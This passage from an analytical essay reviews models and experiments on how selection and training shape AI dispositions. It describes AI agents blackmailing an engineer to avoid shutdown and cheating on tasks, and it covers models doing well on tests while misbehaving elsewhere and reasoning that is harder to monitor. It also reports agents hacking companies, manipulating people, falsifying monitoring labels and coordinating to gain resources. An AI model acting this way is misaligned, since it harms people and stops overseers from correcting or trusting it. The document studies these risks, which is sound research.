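The share returned drifted well below 50 percent in all four populations. Recursive enforcers returned a larger share than first-order enforcers but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many productive trades. Pragmatic enforcers returned about a quarter more beer than either, although with ten runs the difference is only borderline significant (p-values of about 5 percent). The pragmatic enforcers' sharing also declined over time. In the last 20 rounds, the other three populations returned about 6 percent. The ranking by share returned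 was the same when Chassang used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

The equations help explain the ranking. Simple altruists lose because selfish farms trade just as freely and invest twice as much. First-order enforcement fails more slowly. In a population of enforcers, a farm that shares its beer but stops checking its partners loses nothing, since nobody checks whether it checks. Once enough farms have stopped checking, selfish farms can find partners again. Adding a rule against farms that don't check leaves a similar problem, because farms can stop enforcing the new rule without losing anything. The recursive rule solves this problem because a farm that drops any part of the rule violates it, and a rare violator has almost nobody to trade with.

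But this works only while selfish farms are rare. Let u be their share of the population, and suppose that enforcers return half their beer and trade only with each other. An enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − u and invests half its beer, so its fitness is (1 − u)/2. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability u and invests all its beer, so its fitness is u. Selfish farms therefore spread faster once they exceed one third of the population, and enforcers can recover only if their share rises back above two thirds. If mutations are rare but never stop, the enforcers' long-run share is (1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)], where s is the fraction of beer they return and N is the number of farms. With s = 1/2 and only ten farms, their share is 1 in 513.

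Pragmatic enforcers last longest because they stop acting on their principles when doing so would eliminate them. In the equations, they trade with everyone and share nothing while they are a minority, which makes them exactly as fit as selfish farms. Once they are a majority, they trade only with each other, and they begin sharing when they are numerous enough to do so without being outcompeted. If they eventually return half their beer, they must make up at least two thirds of the population before they start sharing. They never spread more slowly than selfish farms, so in the long run the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

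That guarantee assumes that mutations from selfish to pragmatic are as common as the reverse. Chassang considers this optimistic for language-model agents, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it, and the decline in his simulations is consistent with that. Another drawback is that, in the equations, people get nothing while pragmatic farms are in the minority, and during that time nobody could distinguish pragmatic farms from selfish ones by their conduct. Christiano's patient altruist has the same drawback, though a pragmatic farm has a stated threshold for when it will start sharing. The constitution Chassang tested is less severe, since it returns 30 percent even when the partner makes no commitment.

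All three kinds of enforcement require farms to read each other's constitutions. A farm that displayed a generous constitution and ignored it could trade with everyone and keep all its beer. Chassang points out that although Anthropic publishes details of the constitution for its model Claude, outsiders would find it hard to verify that Claude applies it in every important decision. He suggests that agents might judge partners by their observed choices instead. Enforcement also depends on agents needing partners, so it fails if production becomes concentrated in a few integrated firms. Concentrated power would also prevent Hendrycks's AI Leviathan from working.

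### Helping humans as insurance

Chassang's farms get nothing in return for the beer they send to humans. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT assume instead that AIs sometimes need people to rescue them. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. If people prefer to restore copies that have helped them, helpfulness works like insurance, putting a lineage at a disadvantage in normal times but helping it recover from a disaster.

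In the model, a shared failure occurs in each AI generation with probability p. Helping humans costs a copy a fraction c of its normal reproduction. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. A lineage may also be able to restore itself, and R is its own capacity to do so divided by the human capacity. If people offer only restoration, the share of helpful copies that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is:

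p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)R/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The other terms subtract what self-directed copies gain through people's mistakes and what the lineage can do without people.

If the failure probability is 2 percent and the cost of helping is 10 percent, selection favors a lineage in which 20 percent of copies help humans, provided that targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot repair itself. That share falls to about 8 percent when targeting is 90 percent accurate, and to zero when accuracy is below about 86 percent. Even with perfect targeting, helpfulness disappears once the lineage's own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of the human capacity. If people also reward helpful copies in normal times, and the extra reward covers the cost of helping after allowing for targeting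 errors, selection favors a lineage in which every copy helps. Helpfulness can therefore survive even where it looks like a pure handicap in ordinary competition, but only while someone compensates for that handicap.

Lo and Zhao then examine whether these conditions would last. A lineage can put resources into its own backup systems, and once these protect it more than the same resources spent on helping people would, selection no longer favors helpfulness at all. AI autonomy can also grow without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy gets less human help as the AI population grows.

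Targeting may die out too. Someone has to evaluate the AIs and direct help to the right ones, but people who skip this work may benefit anyway. If everyone benefits equally, those who do the work fall behind and targeting disappears. If the evaluators keep some of the benefit, targeting can survive, but only once enough people take part to make AIs noticeably more helpful. The model assumes that people inherit their willingness to evaluate. It leaves out the option of governments funding evaluation through taxes instead.

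Somewhat helpful AIs may still not help enough to keep humans alive. Helpfulness reached the level humans needed within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred. In this model, AIs that depend entirely on people for repair cannot drive humanity to extinction, because they lose the help they need to recover as the human population declines.

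Direct control over which AIs reproduce can favor helpful ones, but harsher control is not always better. In one example, evaluators misjudge 10 percent of copies, helping humans reduces a copy's reproduction by 10 percent, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 percent. Honestly helpful copies reproduce most if copies judged self-directed lose between about 12 and 56 percent of their offspring. Openly self-directed copies do best under a milder penalty, and fakers do best under a harsher one because evaluators sometimes penalize honest copies by mistake but never penalize successful fakers.

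Control can make helpful AIs common, but when it ends, the penalty disappears and the disadvantage of helping remains. Selection then favors whatever the remaining incentives favor. Suppose people help all AIs indiscriminately, helping humans reduces an AI's reproductive success by 5 percent per generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully helpful to self-directed copies would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value, since 0.95^50 is roughly 0.077. The decline can also be slow enough to mislead observers. In three other simulations, where people still chose which AIs to help, the average helpful share stayed at or above 87 percent throughout the first human generation after control ended, but the long-run levels were 48, 20 and 38 percent.

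### Where the models disagree

Lo and Zhao find that imperfect judgment can sustain some helpfulness, while Ely and Szentes find that any imperfection ruins the market. They differ in what they assume people can detect. In Lo and Zhao's model, a copy either helps or doesn't, and people can tell which with fixed accuracy. Ely and Szentes allow deviations too small for buyers to notice. Lo and Zhao's assumption probably suits rules with clear violations, such as a ban on copying oneself to outside servers. Ely and Szentes's model seems more accurate for general dispositions like candor, which can weaken by degrees.

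The models also differ on whether principles should relax under pressure. Chassang's results favor principles that do, while Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, find a use for rigid ones. In their model, each copy in a lineage either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct, and only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in 20 percent, the fastest-growing lineage has 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent follow the rule. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. These results depend on all copies facing the same conditions at once. If each copy faced independent conditions, a lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task.

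An agent in this model can learn the right balance from human rewards, but later training that rewards only the task can undo what it learned. The loss takes longer the more experience the agent has had with people, unless its memory is short. Later training cannot undo a fixed prohibition, even a mistaken one that people want to correct.

In terms of the Price equation, a rigid prohibition prevents change between an agent and its successors, while flexible, pragmatic enforcement reduces the agent's disadvantage in how many successors it leaves. Even a prohibition that no training can remove will become rarer if agents without it leave more copies.

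## What experiments and deployed systems show

The models in the previous section start with agents that already have their dispositions. Developers first have to get a disposition into an AI system, then keep it there while training and customers reward other things. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, mostly over a single round of training.

### A conscience for text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built an early artificial conscience and tested it in 25 text adventures, 1980s games in which the player types commands and reads what happens. These games often reward bad conduct. In expert walkthroughs written to reach the highest score, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. To measure such conduct, students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and grading harmful acts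 from 1 to 3, with theft a 2 and murder a 3. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the grades for the harm it does to others in one playthrough.

In the basic agent, a language model suggested commands and a second network estimated how many points each would eventually bring. The conscience was another language model, trained on examples of everyday right and wrong. If it rated a command's immorality above a fixed threshold, the program subtracted 10 from that command's estimated value, which in effect banned it.

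The conscience lowered the average immorality score from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39 percent. The paper's text gives 64 percent, but its tables do not support that figure. The agent's progress barely changed, at 3.68 percent of the available points without the conscience and 3.64 percent with it. About half of the reduction in immorality came from two games, and in three others the score rose. Most of the remaining harm came from errors in the conscience's moral ratings. When the researchers replaced those ratings with their own grades, the immorality score fell to 0.13, while progress fell only to 3.52 percent.

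They also tried changing the agent's objective instead of blocking its actions. Using the same perfect grades, they took half a point off its reward for each immoral act. Its immorality score was 1.26, about ten times as high as with blocking. A heavier penalty might have done better, but for these simple agents, blocking immoral acts worked better than penalizing them.

The agents were too weak to show how much a conscience would hold back a capable competitor. They earned less than 4 percent of the points, so they solved few of the puzzles that might require harm. The expert walkthroughs avoid most needless harm but still have an average immorality score of 14.12. An agent able to finish the games would face many more conflicts between its conscience and its score, and would therefore fall behind a rival with no conscience.

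### Training on reasons

Developers now also try to build good conduct into the model itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause of the bad behavior was that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so when the models had to act on their own, they fell back on what they had absorbed from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

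Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried "difficult advice" examples, which were much less like the test. In these, a human user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. They worked as well as the larger set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

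Another approach was to train models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

Training a model on scenarios close to the test also made its test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas imitating the test, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. A company that selected models by their blackmail scores could not have distinguished the two. In Eicher's simulations, selection on test scores similarly favored harmful beliefs that scored well.

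These results support the claim that developers can train motivations into a model and that some of them carry over to new situations. They provide less evidence about whether the motivations last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The researchers do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged it to. Competition between companies could lead to that kind of training.

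Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, perhaps because its training had tied good behavior to a particular character. If so, a business that sells the model under its own brand might unknowingly make it more likely to misbehave.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have before showing them examples of good behavior. Models that saw identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Hendrycks counts imitation among the ways AI traits persist, but this result suggests that a firm that copies the training examples of a rival's well-behaved model might not reproduce its values.

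### How much the training explains

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This less encouraging assessment is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carried over to a limited set of tests and one that mostly did not, while Lindsey was judging alignment training in general.

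Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. The case studies show that training has not eliminated such behavior in current models, but they cannot show how common it is.

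AI motivations may also be getting harder to detect. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Müller and colleagues had argued that people would have to select AIs by outward behavior. If less of a model's reasoning is visible, that selection becomes less accurate unless researchers can read the model's internal activity, which Lindsey's team is trying to do.

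In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based this short review entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

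If the risk is low because models have limited ability, that protection will weaken as they improve, even if their motivations stay the same. Better scores on alignment tests would not show that models are safer, either. As Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training made its models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

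### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when training rewards success with an audience. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience had chosen. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

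The models were prompted to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts. After training, GPT-4o checked new messages for misleading content. In the sales task, this meant unfair or deceptive practices. El and Zou call misleading content in the other two tasks disinformation, but GPT-4o checked only for figures that did not appear in the source. In one post, for example, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

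The results for the second version of the training were:

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
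| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content became more common in five of the six cases. The share of campaign speeches with populist language also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent.

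The instructions to stay truthful therefore did not prevent the increase, although the large majority of messages still passed the check for misleading content. Every model received such instructions, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the messages would have been without them.

It is also unclear whether dishonesty helped the models win. Hendrycks's stricter test requires a trait to help cause some variants to spread more than others. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. The audience may have liked a livelier style, and the false details may have been a side effect. If so, they would still harm customers, but developers could probably remove them without losing sales.

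The results also depended on the kind of audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. The models again learned to win. Relative to their starting rates, deceptive sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average and populist language by 19 percent, but the rate of invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average. Encouragement of unsafe behavior, which had risen with the first audience, fell slightly. This fits Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome of selection depends on what the selectors want. Less reassuringly, both audiences rewarded models whose sales pitches became more deceptive.

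Real customers can check claims and punish false ones, as El and Zou acknowledge. In a test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received a product and found out that the description was wrong. (The 925 choices also came from just 38 people, so the result is less certain than the number suggests.)

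When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. With this kind of institutional safeguard, a supplier can prevent all its customers from competing in a particular way. El and Zou still ran the election experiment on Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and train without asking the supplier.

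### The model users wanted back

OpenAI faced similar pressure in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew an update within days of release because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem by weakening the signal that had kept flattery in check.

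The episode supports both sides of the argument about domestication. Selection for approval helped produce a manipulative trait, as Hendrycks had warned it could, and the company's tests before release did not stop it. Yet people noticed the flattery, perhaps only because it was so crude, and got rid of that version, much as breeders would.

That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested. The company soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI still decided which model to run, but users' attachment kept GPT-4o in use longer than planned. In Hendrycks's terms, their attachment raised its fitness. He had predicted that people would resist switching off an artificial companion, and here they did so without the model trying to preserve itself. Users may have missed GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery, such as familiarity.

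### Developers under competition

Hendrycks's remedy also requires companies to keep spending on safety when rivals might not. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton, who left to join METR, cites two incidents from the summer of 2026: hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic models manipulated people on the internet. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

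Competition does not always stop AI companies from slowing down. On August 18, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Slower reinforcement learning gives developers more time to find loopholes in the rewards.

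But the slowdowns came only after a serious incident, whereas Hendrycks wants safeguards in place beforehand. The slowdowns also don't show that either company would hold back for long if its rivals sped up. If companies relax their limits whenever a rival gains on them, they will keep the motivations they design only while they can do so without falling behind.

The same summer produced the nearest thing so far to a population of AIs outside human control. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, describe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) a succession of AI "civilizations" at OpenAI, each starting afresh after the previous one was destroyed. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. This shows that agents can coordinate against their developers' wishes, as Hendrycks feared the AIs in his Leviathan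 might. It is not yet evidence of natural selection over many generations without human control, which would require later groups to inherit whatever had helped earlier agents survive or spread.
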